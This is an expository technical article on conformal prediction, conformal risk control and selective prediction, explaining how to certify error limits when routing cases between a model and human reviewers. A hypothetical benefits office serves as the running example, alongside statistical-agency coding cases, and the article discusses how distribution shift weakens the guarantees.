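# Coverage guarantees of conformal and selective prediction under distribution shift

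## Automated caseloads and the terms needed to describe their guarantees

Conformal prediction and selective prediction are statistical methods for deciding when an organisation can rely on a model's answer and when a person should look at the case. They suit work that consists of many similar decisions, such as benefit claims, invoices or survey forms. For each case, a model produces a proposed outcome and a score for how doubtful it is. If the score is below a threshold, the proposal becomes the decision. Otherwise the case goes to a person, which is called referral. The organisation sets the threshold using past cases whose correct outcomes it knows, and the methods derive a limit on error from those cases. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to other measures of error, such as money wrongly paid. All these limits depend on new cases being like the past ones. Distribution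 shift is a departure from that condition, and it can result from a change in the applicants or in the rules.

### Offices that already work this way

Statistical agencies are the clearest example. Employers in the United States describe workplace injuries in free text, and an agency has to turn each description into standard codes for details such as the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury and the part of the body. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* describes a model that assigns a code whenever its confidence exceeds a predetermined threshold. For 2014 the model assigned 26% of occupation codes and no codes of any other type. By 2019 it assigned about 85% of all codes, and for 2021–22 about 92%. The Bureau has described choosing the threshold by trying a cutoff, keeping the human code for everything below it, checking the result against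 gold-standard codes, and repeating to find the cutoff with the best overall quality. This is a sensible way to find a good threshold, but it doesn't provide a limit on error that holds with a stated probability.

AIML4OS, a project on machine learning in official statistics, started from the error rate instead. It set a cutoff of 0.91 for automatic text matching because that kept errors below 3–4%, roughly the rate for manual coding. This left a lot of work to do, since text matching and a neural network together could automatically code 38% of occupation entries and only 13% of industry entries.

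The same problem arises with financial documents, where a small transcription error can change an amount tenfold, as when a system reads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) treats the choice between machine and reviewer as a routing problem that accounts for the error left in the automated output, the reviewers' capacity and the cost of review. The framework is theoretical, and the paper reports no performance results.

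### Calibration, scores and prediction sets

The calibration set consists of the past cases used to set the threshold. Their correct outcomes must be known, and the model must not have been trained on them, because models usually do better on their training cases. A set of about 500 cases can be enough, as in the opening example of *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022).

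The calibration cases and the new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in whatever order they come. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give two standard ways to obtain exchangeable cases. They can be drawn independently from one distribution, or at random without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeable cases all have the same distribution, but they need not be independent.

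Suppose 999 calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable, and each has a score, with no ties. The new case is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 2% chance of being among the 20 highest. This argument doesn't require a good model, but it does require the new case to be exchangeable with the others, and good results on old data are no evidence of that. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, cites a model for price statistics that reached 97.4% on labelled test data but coded only 41.4% of expenditure correctly on new data from hard-discount shops. The second figure weights products by spending, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to the weighting alone.

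Each case receives a number called its score, which is higher when the model's answer is more doubtful. (Many authors use a confidence value instead, which is lower when the answer is more doubtful.) Suppose a model gives an application for benefits a probability of 0.90 for full payment, 0.07 for reduced payment and 0.03 for refusal. A simple score is one minus the highest probability, here 0.10, and with a threshold of 0.15 the office would automate the case. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the highest probability in this way to decide when an image classifier should abstain. They note that only the ranking matters. The model's 0.90 may be a very inaccurate probability and still be useful for this purpose, provided that clearer cases get higher values.

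Conformal prediction scores every possible outcome of a case and rules out those that score above a threshold. The remaining outcomes form the prediction set. In the same example, full payment scores 0.10, reduced payment 0.93 and refusal 0.97. A threshold of 0.95 leaves full and reduced payment in the set, while a threshold of 0.50 leaves only full payment. An office could automate every case with a single outcome in its set and refer the rest.

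### Two meanings of "coverage"

In conformal prediction, coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct outcome. The user picks a permitted failure rate, alpha, and the target is coverage of at least 1 − alpha, or at least 90% when alpha is 0.1.

"Coverage" has an unrelated meaning in selective prediction. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined it as the average share of cases that a classifier accepts, and Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) still use it this way in *Leveraging Data to Say No*. In a conformal paper, "90% coverage" therefore means that the prediction set contains the correct outcome in nine cases out of ten, while in a selective prediction paper it means that the model answered nine cases out of ten, rightly or wrongly. The term is most confusing when a paper combines the two methods. *Selective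 Conformal Risk Control* (2025), for example, uses "coverage" for the share of accepted cases and then builds conformal prediction sets for those cases.

Official statistics has its own names for the share of incoming cases that a model decides without a person. Dahl, Johansen and Vedel (2024) explain in *Breaking the HISCO Barrier* that work on occupation coding uses the term "production rate", and Britain's Office for National Statistics reports a "match rate" in the ONS Data Science Campus' *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*. Here, that share is called the automation rate, and coverage always has the conformal meaning.

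An automation rate means little without its error rate. Dahl and colleagues describe an earlier system that coded occupations in German survey data. It got 65% right when it coded every answer itself. Reaching 90% required people to code about 40% of the answers.

### A benefits office and its two error rates

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month. Of these, 70% are routine, 20% come from self-employed people and 10% are cross-border cases, in which the applicant lives in one country and works in another. The office uses a model whose confidence is highest on routine applications, so most of them are automated. The model is also most accurate on these applications.

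| Type of application | Received | Automated | Referred | Wrong automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7,000 | 6,650 (95%) | 350 | 66.5 (1%) |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 1,400 (70%) | 600 | 42 (3%) |
| Cross-border | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 600 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 10,000 | 8,450 (84.5%) | 1,550 | 148.5 (1.76%) |

The errors are long-run averages, hence the halves. In a typical month the model decides 8,450 cases and gets about 148 of them wrong.

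Marginal risk is the number of those errors divided by all incoming cases, which is 148.5 out of 10,000, or 1.49%. Selective risk divides the same errors by the automated decisions only, which gives 148.5 out of 8,450, or 1.76%. Both are within the 2% limit the office set itself. Let A be 1 if the model decides a case and 0 if a person does, let L be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let E denote the average over cases. Then marginal risk is E[L × A] and selective risk is E[L × A] / E[A]. Since E[A] is the automation rate, marginal risk equals selective risk times the automation rate and can never exceed selective risk.

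The two risks can also differ widely. If the office automated only the 400 cross-border cases and referred everything else, 40 errors would remain. Marginal risk would fall to 0.4%, while selective risk would rise to 10%. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends the marginal measure for an organisation with a fixed limit on total harm, and the selective measure where only low-risk cases should be automated. The selective figure is the relevant one for an applicant who has just had an automated decision. It is also harder to control because the number of automated cases in the denominator is random, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out.

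A conformal guarantee of 95% coverage caps the marginal risk at 5%, but it does not cap the selective risk at that level. Suppose the 8,450 automated cases are the ones whose prediction set contains a single outcome. On average, 500 of the 10,000 sets miss the correct outcome. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that the method does not control how such misses are spread over sets of different sizes. The selective risk could therefore be anywhere from 0, if all 500 misses are among the referred cases, to 5.9%, if all are among the automated ones. An office with a 2% limit on selective risk needs a guarantee on that risk itself.

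The benefits office needs a certificate, which is a statement that a risk lies below a limit, with a stated probability of being wrong and stated assumptions. The limit is again written alpha, and delta is the permitted probability that the certificate is false. Geifman and El-Yaniv certified an error limit of 2% for a photograph classifier, with a delta of 0.1% and an automation rate of almost 60%. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. The benefits office example assumes a true rate of 1.76%, but a real office would know only the results on its calibration set.

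Marginal and selective risk do not show how error rates differ between groups. The office meets its limit on average, but cross-border applicants get wrong automated decisions at five times the limit. They receive under 5% of the automated decisions but 27% of the wrong ones. The two measures also cover only the residual risk, the error that remains in automated decisions after the doubtful cases have gone to people. They exclude what people do with the 1,550 referrals. Lonkar asks evaluators to record how often reviewers correct a machine error, how often they let one pass and how often they change an answer that was right.

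### Three kinds of shift

The 1.76% figure applies to one mix of applicants under one set of rules. The source is the distribution the calibration cases came from, and the target is the distribution of the cases the office now decides. The two can differ in three basic ways.

Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the probability of each correct outcome for a given case stays the same. For example, the office might receive more cross-border applications after a large employer across the border starts hiring. Each application would still be as likely to deserve full payment as an identical one was last year.

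Under label shift, the frequencies of the correct outcomes change, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose an advertising campaign prompts many people to apply who do not qualify. More applications now deserve refusal, but they look like those that deserved it in earlier months. Suppose also that a payslip is missing from 20% of the applications that deserve refusal and from 5% of the others. If 10% of all applications deserve refusal, 31% of those without a payslip do. If the campaign raises the overall share to 20%, the share among applications without a payslip rises to 50%. Under covariate shift, it would have stayed at 31%.

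Concept shift is a change in the correct outcome for the same case. For example, if Parliament lowers the limit on applicants' savings, the correct decision on the same file can change from full payment in June to refusal in July.

Everyday descriptions match these terms only loosely. "The mix has changed" can mean covariate shift or label shift. The office may not be able to tell which from the incoming files alone, because both make the files look different overall. To tell them apart, it needs correct outcomes for some of the new cases. "The rules have changed" means concept shift, which may leave the files looking the same as before.

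"The population has changed" is the most ambiguous of the three. It may mean only that a familiar kind of case has become more common. The density ratio measures how much more common a kind of case is in the target than in the source. If cross-border applications go from 10% to 20% of the caseload, for example, their ratio is 2. But a new population can also bring cases with no precedent in the calibration set, such as refugees under a new protection scheme whose papers no earlier applicant had. Their share of the source is zero, so they have no finite ratio. The guarantees that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove for covariate and label shift both require a finite ratio.

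Automated injury coding in the United States has faced both new kinds of cases and a new classification. For 2020, Bureau of Labor Statistics staff coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" by hand, because such cases were new and numerous. The automation rate for occupation codes dropped from 90% to 65%, according to the Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). For 2023, the Bureau adopted a new version of its injury classification and had to convert its old training cases, some of which had no direct equivalent. The automation rate for nature-of-injury codes fell from 95% to 72%, while the rate for occupation codes, which belong to a separate classification, rose from 83% to 89%. These percentages measure how much the model coded, not whether the codes that stayed automatic were as accurate as before.

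## How conformal prediction and conformal risk control set a threshold

Split conformal prediction is the simplest way to turn decided cases into a threshold with a limit on error. It is called "split" because some cases train the model and others calibrate it. Full conformal prediction, an older form, uses every case for both purposes, but it has to retrain the model for each possible outcome of each new case. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook that practitioners more often use the split form for this reason.

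### From 999 scores to a threshold

Suppose the benefits office has a trained model and 999 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage, so alpha is 0.1. It proceeds as follows.

1. Score each calibration case by taking one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome.
2. Sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases. Here that is 1,000 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 900th score. Suppose it is 0.60.
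4. For each new case, score every possible outcome in the same way and keep those that score 0.60 or less. These are the outcomes to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.40.

For the earlier application with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the prediction set contains only full payment. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 give a set with two outcomes. Probabilities of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 give an empty set, which counts as a miss because it can't contain the correct outcome.

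The "n + 1" accounts for the new case, and it matters most when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula gives the tenth-smallest score as the threshold, for coverage of 91%. Without the "+ 1", it would give the ninth-smallest, for coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. With fewer than nine cases, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every outcome.

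The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues also describes the method as a test of each outcome in turn, which gives the same sets as the threshold. Suppose refusal scores 0.97 for a new application, and 29 of the 999 calibration scores are at least that high. If refusal were correct, the new application would be one of 30 cases in 1,000 that look at least this odd. That is 3%, which is below 10%, so the office rules refusal out.

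### Why this gives 90% coverage

The office doesn't yet know the correct outcome for a new application, but the prediction set contains it exactly when its score is no higher than the 900th calibration score. If no two scores are equal, this happens exactly when the new score is among the 900 lowest of the 1,000 scores, which are the 999 calibration scores and the new one. As before, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability of coverage is 900/1,000, or 90%.

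The proof uses exchangeability only to establish that the new score is equally likely to take any rank, and the rest is counting. If cross-border applications double, the office can still compute the 900th score and build sets from it, and the sets will look normal. But the new score may be among the highest 100 much more often than one time in ten. Weighted versions of the method can repair some of these failures.

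Without tied scores, coverage is never more than 1/(n + 1) above the target. Ties can raise coverage further but can't lower it below the target. Rounding probabilities to whole percentages can create ties, so an office whose model does this may get larger sets than it needs.

Exchangeability is also why the calibration cases are kept out of training. The training cases can come from another office or another decade, since only the calibration cases and the new cases have to be exchangeable. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues covers a less obvious mistake, in which someone tries two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the smaller error and calibrates it on the same cases. The guarantee no longer holds, because the choice of model depended on those cases but not on the new one.

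### What the 90% is an average of

The probability in the proof is taken over both the random draw of the calibration set and the random draw of the next case. But an office draws its calibration set once and then uses the resulting threshold for thousands of decisions. That one draw fixes the office's long-run coverage, and the guarantee bounds only the average coverage over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn.

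Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of long-run coverage across calibration sets, a result they credit to Vladimir Vovk. If n is the number of calibration cases and l is (n + 1) × alpha rounded down, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l. For 1,000 calibration cases and alpha of 0.1, the parameters are 901 and 100. The mean is 90.0% and the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. About 48% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. The standard deviation is about 3 points with 100 cases and 0.3 points with 10,000.

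The benefits office receives 120,000 applications a year, so if coverage were 88% instead of 90%, 2,400 more sets a year would omit the correct outcome. This would not violate the guarantee. The Beta distribution also requires independent cases, whereas the guarantee on average coverage requires only exchangeability.

Like the two error rates, coverage is an average over kinds of applicant. In an extreme case like those Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the benefits office could have 90% coverage even if its sets missed the correct outcome in every cross-border application, provided that these made up 10% of applications and the sets contained the correct outcome in all the others.

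### Coverage is not accuracy among automated cases

Suppose the office automates each application whose prediction set contains a single outcome and refers the rest. The table shows one way 10,000 applications could result in exactly 90% coverage.

| Prediction set | Applications | Contains the correct outcome | Misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 8,000 | 7,040 (88%) | 960 |
| Two outcomes | 2,000 | 1,960 (98%) | 40 |
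| All | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000 |

The office gets 12% of its automated decisions wrong, although "90% coverage" might suggest 10%. The two-outcome sets raise the average coverage, but people decide those cases, so the higher coverage doesn't help applicants who get an automated decision.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) derives the error rate among single-outcome sets for yes-or-no decisions. Since an empty set always misses and a set with both outcomes never does, all the other misses must be in the single-outcome sets. Their error rate is therefore alpha minus the share of empty sets, all divided by the share of single-outcome sets. If alpha is 10%, half the sets contain one outcome and none are empty, then 20% of the decisions automated from single-outcome sets are wrong.

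Because the benefits office has three possible outcomes, two-outcome sets can also miss, so the formula gives an upper limit. In the example the limit is 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%, and the actual rate is 12%. The office can estimate this limit without knowing any correct outcomes, by counting the empty and single-outcome sets as they come in. But the estimate assumes that the overall miss rate is alpha. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out a problem that earlier papers overlooked: with one fixed calibration set, the miss rate can be above alpha, so the formula needs a safety margin. After a shift the estimate could be far too low, and the office might not be able to tell from the counts alone.

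The gap between coverage and accuracy can be much larger than two points. Suppose the model gives each of the three outcomes an independent random score. Calibration still produces 90% coverage, mostly by making the sets large. About 73% of the sets contain all three outcomes, 24% contain two and 2.7% contain one. The single-outcome sets contain the true outcome only a third of the time.

*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) points out that coverage among selected sets may be much lower than 1 − alpha. Automating the single-outcome cases is one such selection. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) designs scores that favour single-outcome sets and small sets, subject to a constraint on coverage. This can raise the automation rate, but it does not solve the problem, because the constraint applies to all the sets together rather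 than to the single-outcome sets alone.

With some extra labelled cases, the office can at least check for the problem by measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend. This would reveal the 88% in the table. The office could also choose a smaller alpha. An alpha of 1.6% would bring the upper limit down to 2% if 80% of the sets still contained a single outcome. But a smaller alpha makes the sets larger, so that share would probably fall below 80%.

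### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from one kind of loss, missing the correct outcome, to the average of other losses, provided that more caution never increases the loss. A number, lambda, sets the degree of caution. For the benefits office, lambda can be the confidence that a proposal must exceed to become an automated decision, so at a lambda of 1 the office refers everything.

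The loss for a case must have a known maximum, B, must never rise as lambda rises, and must be no more than alpha at the highest lambda. The "automated and wrong" loss meets all three conditions. It is 1 if the model decides the case wrongly and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. Raising lambda can turn a wrong automated decision into a referral, but not the reverse.

Let R(lambda) be the average loss on the n calibration cases. The office chooses the smallest lambda for which

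n/(n + 1) × R(lambda) + B/(n + 1) ≤ alpha.

This amounts to adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the calibration set and requiring the average loss to stay within the limit. With 999 calibration cases, an alpha of 0.02 and a B of 1, the number of errors plus one must be no more than 20, so the office can allow at most 19 errors. To find the threshold, it could rank the calibration cases from most to least confident and count the wrong answers from the top. The confidence of the 20th wrong answer becomes lambda, and the model decides only cases with confidence above lambda.

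The proof compares this lambda with one that the office could choose if it also knew the loss of the new case.

1. Call the second value lambda*. It is the smallest lambda at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is no more than alpha.
2. The new case's loss is at most B. Any lambda that passes the office's test therefore also passes the test with the real loss, so lambda* is no higher than the office's lambda.
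3. Since more caution never increases the loss, the new case's loss at the office's lambda is no higher than its loss at lambda*.
4. Lambda* depends on the n + 1 cases but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected loss at lambda* is their average loss, which is at most alpha.

The expected loss of the new case is therefore at most alpha. The third step requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, and the fourth relies on exchangeability. If the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the correct outcome and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction. With 999 cases and an alpha of 0.1, at most 99 calibration scores may exceed the threshold, so the threshold is again the 900th score.

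The method isn't very conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, the expected loss is at least alpha − 2B/(n + 1), so in the example it is between 1.8% and 2%.

B has a large effect when the loss is an amount of money. Suppose the office wants wrong automated payments to average no more than €20 per application, and no single payment can be wrong by more than €5,000, so B is €5,000. With 999 calibration cases, the total wrongly paid on them plus B must be no more than €20,000, so that total can be at most €15,000. If B were €20,000, the office could not allow any wrong payments in its calibration set.

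Controlling the loss "automated and wrong" limits marginal risk, because the average includes referred cases, which have a loss of zero. A 2% limit permits 200 wrong decisions in 10,000 applications. If the model decides half the applications, those 200 errors are 4% of its decisions. At the office's usual automation rate of 84.5%, the same limit permits a selective risk of about 2.4%. Selective risk needs a separate method, because referring more cases can increase it.

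### A limit that holds for one calibration set

Like coverage, the limit in conformal risk control applies to an average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images from bowel examinations, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed. They set alpha at 10%, calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on another 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, within the limit, but the standard deviation across splits was 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

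An office needs a guarantee about the one threshold it actually uses. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) provides one. With probability at least 1 − delta over the choice of calibration set, the true risk at the chosen threshold is at most alpha. This is a full certificate because it has both an alpha and a delta.

This method replaces the average loss on the calibration set with an upper confidence bound on the true risk. For each lambda, the true risk exceeds the bound with probability at most delta. The method then chooses the smallest lambda for which the bound is below alpha at that lambda and at every higher one.

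The probability that the office chooses too low a lambda is at most delta, however many thresholds it considers. The true risk never rises with lambda, so it crosses alpha at one point, and the office can choose too low a lambda only if the confidence bound fails at that point, which happens with probability at most delta. If the risk could rise with lambda, testing many thresholds would normally increase the chance that one of them passes by luck.

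The choice of confidence bound matters a lot for small limits. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds the square root of ln(1/delta)/(2n) to the average loss. With 999 cases and a delta of 10%, that adds 3.4 percentage points, so the office could not certify a 2% limit even with no errors. Bates and colleagues present this bound only as an illustration. For losses that are either 0 or 1, they recommend the exact binomial bound, which would let the office certify 2% with up to 13 errors.

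The next table compares the methods for 999 independent calibration cases and a 2% limit on marginal risk. The last column is the probability that the chosen threshold's true risk exceeds 2%, assuming no two confidence values are equal and the model makes enough errors for the limit to matter.

| Method | Errors allowed | Probability that the true risk exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 47% |
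| Exact binomial bound, delta = 10% | 13 | 6.5% |
| Exact binomial bound, delta = 1% | 9 | 0.5% |

With 19 errors allowed, the true marginal risk would be between about 1.2% and 3% for 95% of calibration sets. That range may be acceptable for an organisation that recalibrates often or runs many systems, since high and low results will tend to cancel out. An office that calibrates once a year and reports to an auditor has more reason to allow only 13 or 9 errors, although it will have to refer more cases. Similarly, for a 90% probability that coverage is at least 90%, the office would use the 912th score instead of the 900th.

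For losses that can take many values, such as money, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound that accounts for how much the losses vary. If most wrong payments are small, this bound can be much tighter than bounds that use only the maximum loss. All of these results assume independent cases from one distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability. They also apply only to a single calibration, so an office that keeps testing new data until a threshold passes needs an anytime-valid method, which allows repeated looks at the data.

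### When more caution can increase the loss

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that when the loss never rises with lambda, these methods can search from the least cautious setting towards the most cautious and stop at the first one that passes. Selective risk doesn't allow this because it can rise with lambda. Suppose the model decides 8,000 applications and gets 160 wrong, or 2%. The office raises lambda and refers another 1,000 cases, of which only 10 were wrong. The model now decides 7,000 applications and gets 150 wrong, so selective risk rises to 2.14%.

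For losses of this kind, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the original method can fail completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. It fails because the search can stop at an unsafe setting that happened to produce few errors. Suppose the office tries 100 settings, all with a true risk of 3%, before it reaches a safe one, and the errors at each setting are independent of those at the others. A single setting has a 2% chance of producing 19 errors or fewer in 999 cases. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 88%, and the expected risk of the final choice is 2.6%. This example is deliberately unfavourable, because neighbouring thresholds in a real office automate almost the same cases, so the search has fewer independent chances to stop at an unsafe one.

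One remedy from the same 2022 paper is to replace the loss at each lambda with the highest loss at that lambda or any higher one. The new loss never rises as lambda increases, so the guarantee holds again. This adds few referrals if the original loss almost never rises, but otherwise the office may have to refer far more cases than necessary.

Two papers from 2026 work with the original loss. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) consider an office that chooses among m possible thresholds. They assume that the cases are independent and that the final threshold has an average loss within the limit. The expected loss can then exceed alpha by at most the order of the square root of log(m)/n. They also prove that no better rate is possible in general for this way of choosing a threshold.

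The possible excess can be large relative to a small limit. With 100 thresholds and a maximum loss of 1, it is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases, 1.8 points for 10,000 and 0.6 points for 100,000. An office can compensate by aiming for a limit lower by the same amount. For a 2% limit, this is impossible with 1,000 cases, and with 10,000 the office would have to aim for about 0.2%. The number of thresholds makes little difference. Doubling it to 200 raises the excess for 1,000 cases to 6.1 points.

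*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead measures how much the result depends on any single case, by comparing the thresholds chosen with and without one of the n + 1 cases. If leaving a case out raises the average loss by no more than beta, the office can aim for alpha − beta and still have an expected loss of at most alpha. For a loss that never rises with lambda, beta is zero, so the original guarantee is a special case.

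For selective risk, beta depends on how far the threshold can move when one case is removed from the data. The threshold moves little if the model ranks its doubtful cases well, but it can move a long way if the error rate among automated cases stays close to alpha over a wide range of thresholds, because a single error can then decide which of those thresholds pass. In a test on photographs, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated beta at 0.006. Accuracy among the automated cases was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it.

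That correction is about a tenth of the one that Aldirawi and colleagues would require for a similar number of cases, but it has weaker support. The theorem requires the true beta, and Angelopoulos estimated it by repeatedly resampling the calibration data, without a proof that this estimate is reliable. Even 0.6 points would take up almost a third of the benefits office's 2% limit.

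## How selective prediction bounds the error among automated decisions

Selective prediction goes back to a rule for rejecting doubtful cases that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, as Zhou and Wang (2026) note in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. Under Chow's rule, a model refers a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of referral. Suppose a wrong decision costs the benefits office €400 to correct and a referral costs €20. The office should refer every application on which the model is more than 5% likely to be wrong, because 5% of €400 is €20.

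The rule gives the lowest average cost if the office knows both costs and the true probability of error for each case. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that the costs are often hard to state, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. They instead set a limit on selective risk and automate as many cases as that limit allows.

This approach relies on the trade-off between risk and automation rate, which El-Yaniv and Wiener described in 2010 as a curve of selective risk against automation rate. For one of Geifman and El-Yaniv's photograph classifiers, a 2% limit on error allowed an automation rate of 26%, a 5% limit allowed 49%, a 10% limit 65% and a 20% limit 87%. The 5% in Chow's rule instead applies to the most doubtful case that the model still decides, so the average error among automated cases would be lower.

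### The threshold search of 2017

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method searches for the lowest confidence threshold it can certify. The example below uses 999 calibration cases, a 2% limit and a delta of 10%.

1. Sort the cases by confidence and place the threshold at the middle one, so that the model decides the more confident half.
2. Count the errors among those cases and compute an upper confidence bound on the selective risk.
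3. If the bound is below 2%, move the threshold down to automate more cases. Otherwise move it up. Each move halves the range that is left to search.
4. Stop after log₂(999) tests, rounded up, which is 10. Each test uses a tenth of delta, or 1%.

The bound in the second step is the error rate at which the chance of seeing this many errors or fewer is exactly 1%. Suppose the model makes 2 errors on the 500 most confident cases. The bound is 1.7%, so the search moves down to the 749 most confident. If the model makes 7 errors on those, the observed error rate is 0.9%, but the bound is 2.1%, so the search moves back up to the 624 most confident.

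This search produced the 2% certificate for photographs mentioned earlier, using about 25,000 calibration images. On a similar number of test images, the model got 1.9% of its automated answers wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv called the result unprecedented in 2017, but it depended on the lenient top-five count. When only the top label counted, the same 2% limit produced the 26% automation rate above.

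Their proof has a gap. It treats each tested threshold as fixed in advance, but the result of each test determines the next threshold, and all the tests use the same cases. Dividing delta by 10 doesn't fully account for this, because the search could have ended at any of the 999 thresholds.

### A ratio whose denominator moves

As an earlier example showed, selective risk can rise when the office refers more cases, because its denominator, the number of automated cases, shrinks along with the number of errors. Marginal risk does not rise this way because its denominator is fixed. A high threshold also leaves few automated calibration cases from which to estimate selective risk.

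Moreover, selective risk is not the average of a loss that each case has on its own, which is what conformal risk control requires. A simple rewriting fixes this. As before, A is 1 if the model decides the case and L is 1 if its answer is wrong. If the automation rate E[A] is above zero, the following three statements are equivalent:

E[L × A] / E[A] ≤ alpha

E[L × A] ≤ alpha × E[A]

E[A × (L − alpha)] ≤ 0

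The last line is the average of a quantity that the office can compute for every calibration case. With a 2% limit, a referred case counts as 0, a correct automated decision as −0.02 and a wrong one as +0.98, so it takes 49 correct decisions to offset one error. In a typical month the office makes 148.5 errors on 8,450 automated applications, and the limit allows 169. The total is therefore −20.5, and the office meets its limit.

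*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this rewriting. The rewriting makes selective risk testable, but the total doesn't always fall as the threshold rises, because referring a case the model would have got wrong lowers it by 0.98, while referring one the model would have got right raises it by 0.02. The office therefore still has to test thresholds individually.

### Correcting for many thresholds

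A delta of 10% applies to a single test. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck, as in the earlier example of 100 settings. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as multiple hypothesis testing, a problem for which statisticians already had solutions.

For each threshold, the office tests the hypothesis that the selective risk is above 2%. It computes a p-value, the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer if the risk were exactly 2%. Suppose a threshold automates 844 of the 999 calibration cases. With 11 errors among them, the p-value is 8.7%, so the threshold passes at a delta of 10%. With 12 errors, the p-value is 13.9% and the threshold fails.

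The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for several tests, divides delta by the number of thresholds. It works for any set of tests but is often stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds lead to nearly the same cases being automated, so their tests tend to pass or fail together.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing delta among the thresholds. The office orders the thresholds before it looks at the calibration data, usually starting with the most cautious. It then tests each one at the full delta and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most delta. This holds even if the risk rises and falls along the sequence.

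In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) compared fixed-sequence testing with dividing delta among the thresholds, using requests to a voice assistant and a 10% limit on marginal risk. The model could handle 94.0% of the requests with fixed-sequence testing, against 73.8% with delta divided. The gain is less certain for selective risk, because one poor threshold can end the sequence before it reaches better ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points, with delta divided only among those points.

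For selective risk, the sequence also can't begin with the highest thresholds, because they automate too few cases to pass. In their test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that automated fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. With their 15% limit, a threshold that automates 15 cases can pass if all 15 answers are correct. An office with a 2% limit would have to start with a threshold that automates many more cases, and choose that threshold using other data.

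### How many cases each bound needs

The number needed depends on the confidence bound. The clearest comparison is for a threshold with no observed errors.

If the true error rate were 2%, the model would get k cases in a row right with probability 0.98^k, which falls below 10% at k = 114. An office that has fixed one threshold in advance can therefore certify a 2% limit at 90% confidence if the model makes no errors on 114 automated calibration cases. With one error, the office would need 194 cases. This is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound.

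Hoeffding's bound requires ln(1/delta) / (2 × alpha²) cases, which is 2,879. It is so much weaker because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including losses that vary far more than rare errors do. The gap remains when the office tests several thresholds and divides delta among them.

| Thresholds tested | Faultless cases needed, Clopper–Pearson | Faultless cases needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
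| 1, fixed in advance | 114 | 2,879 |
| 10 | 228 | 5,757 |
| 999 | 456 | 11,512 |

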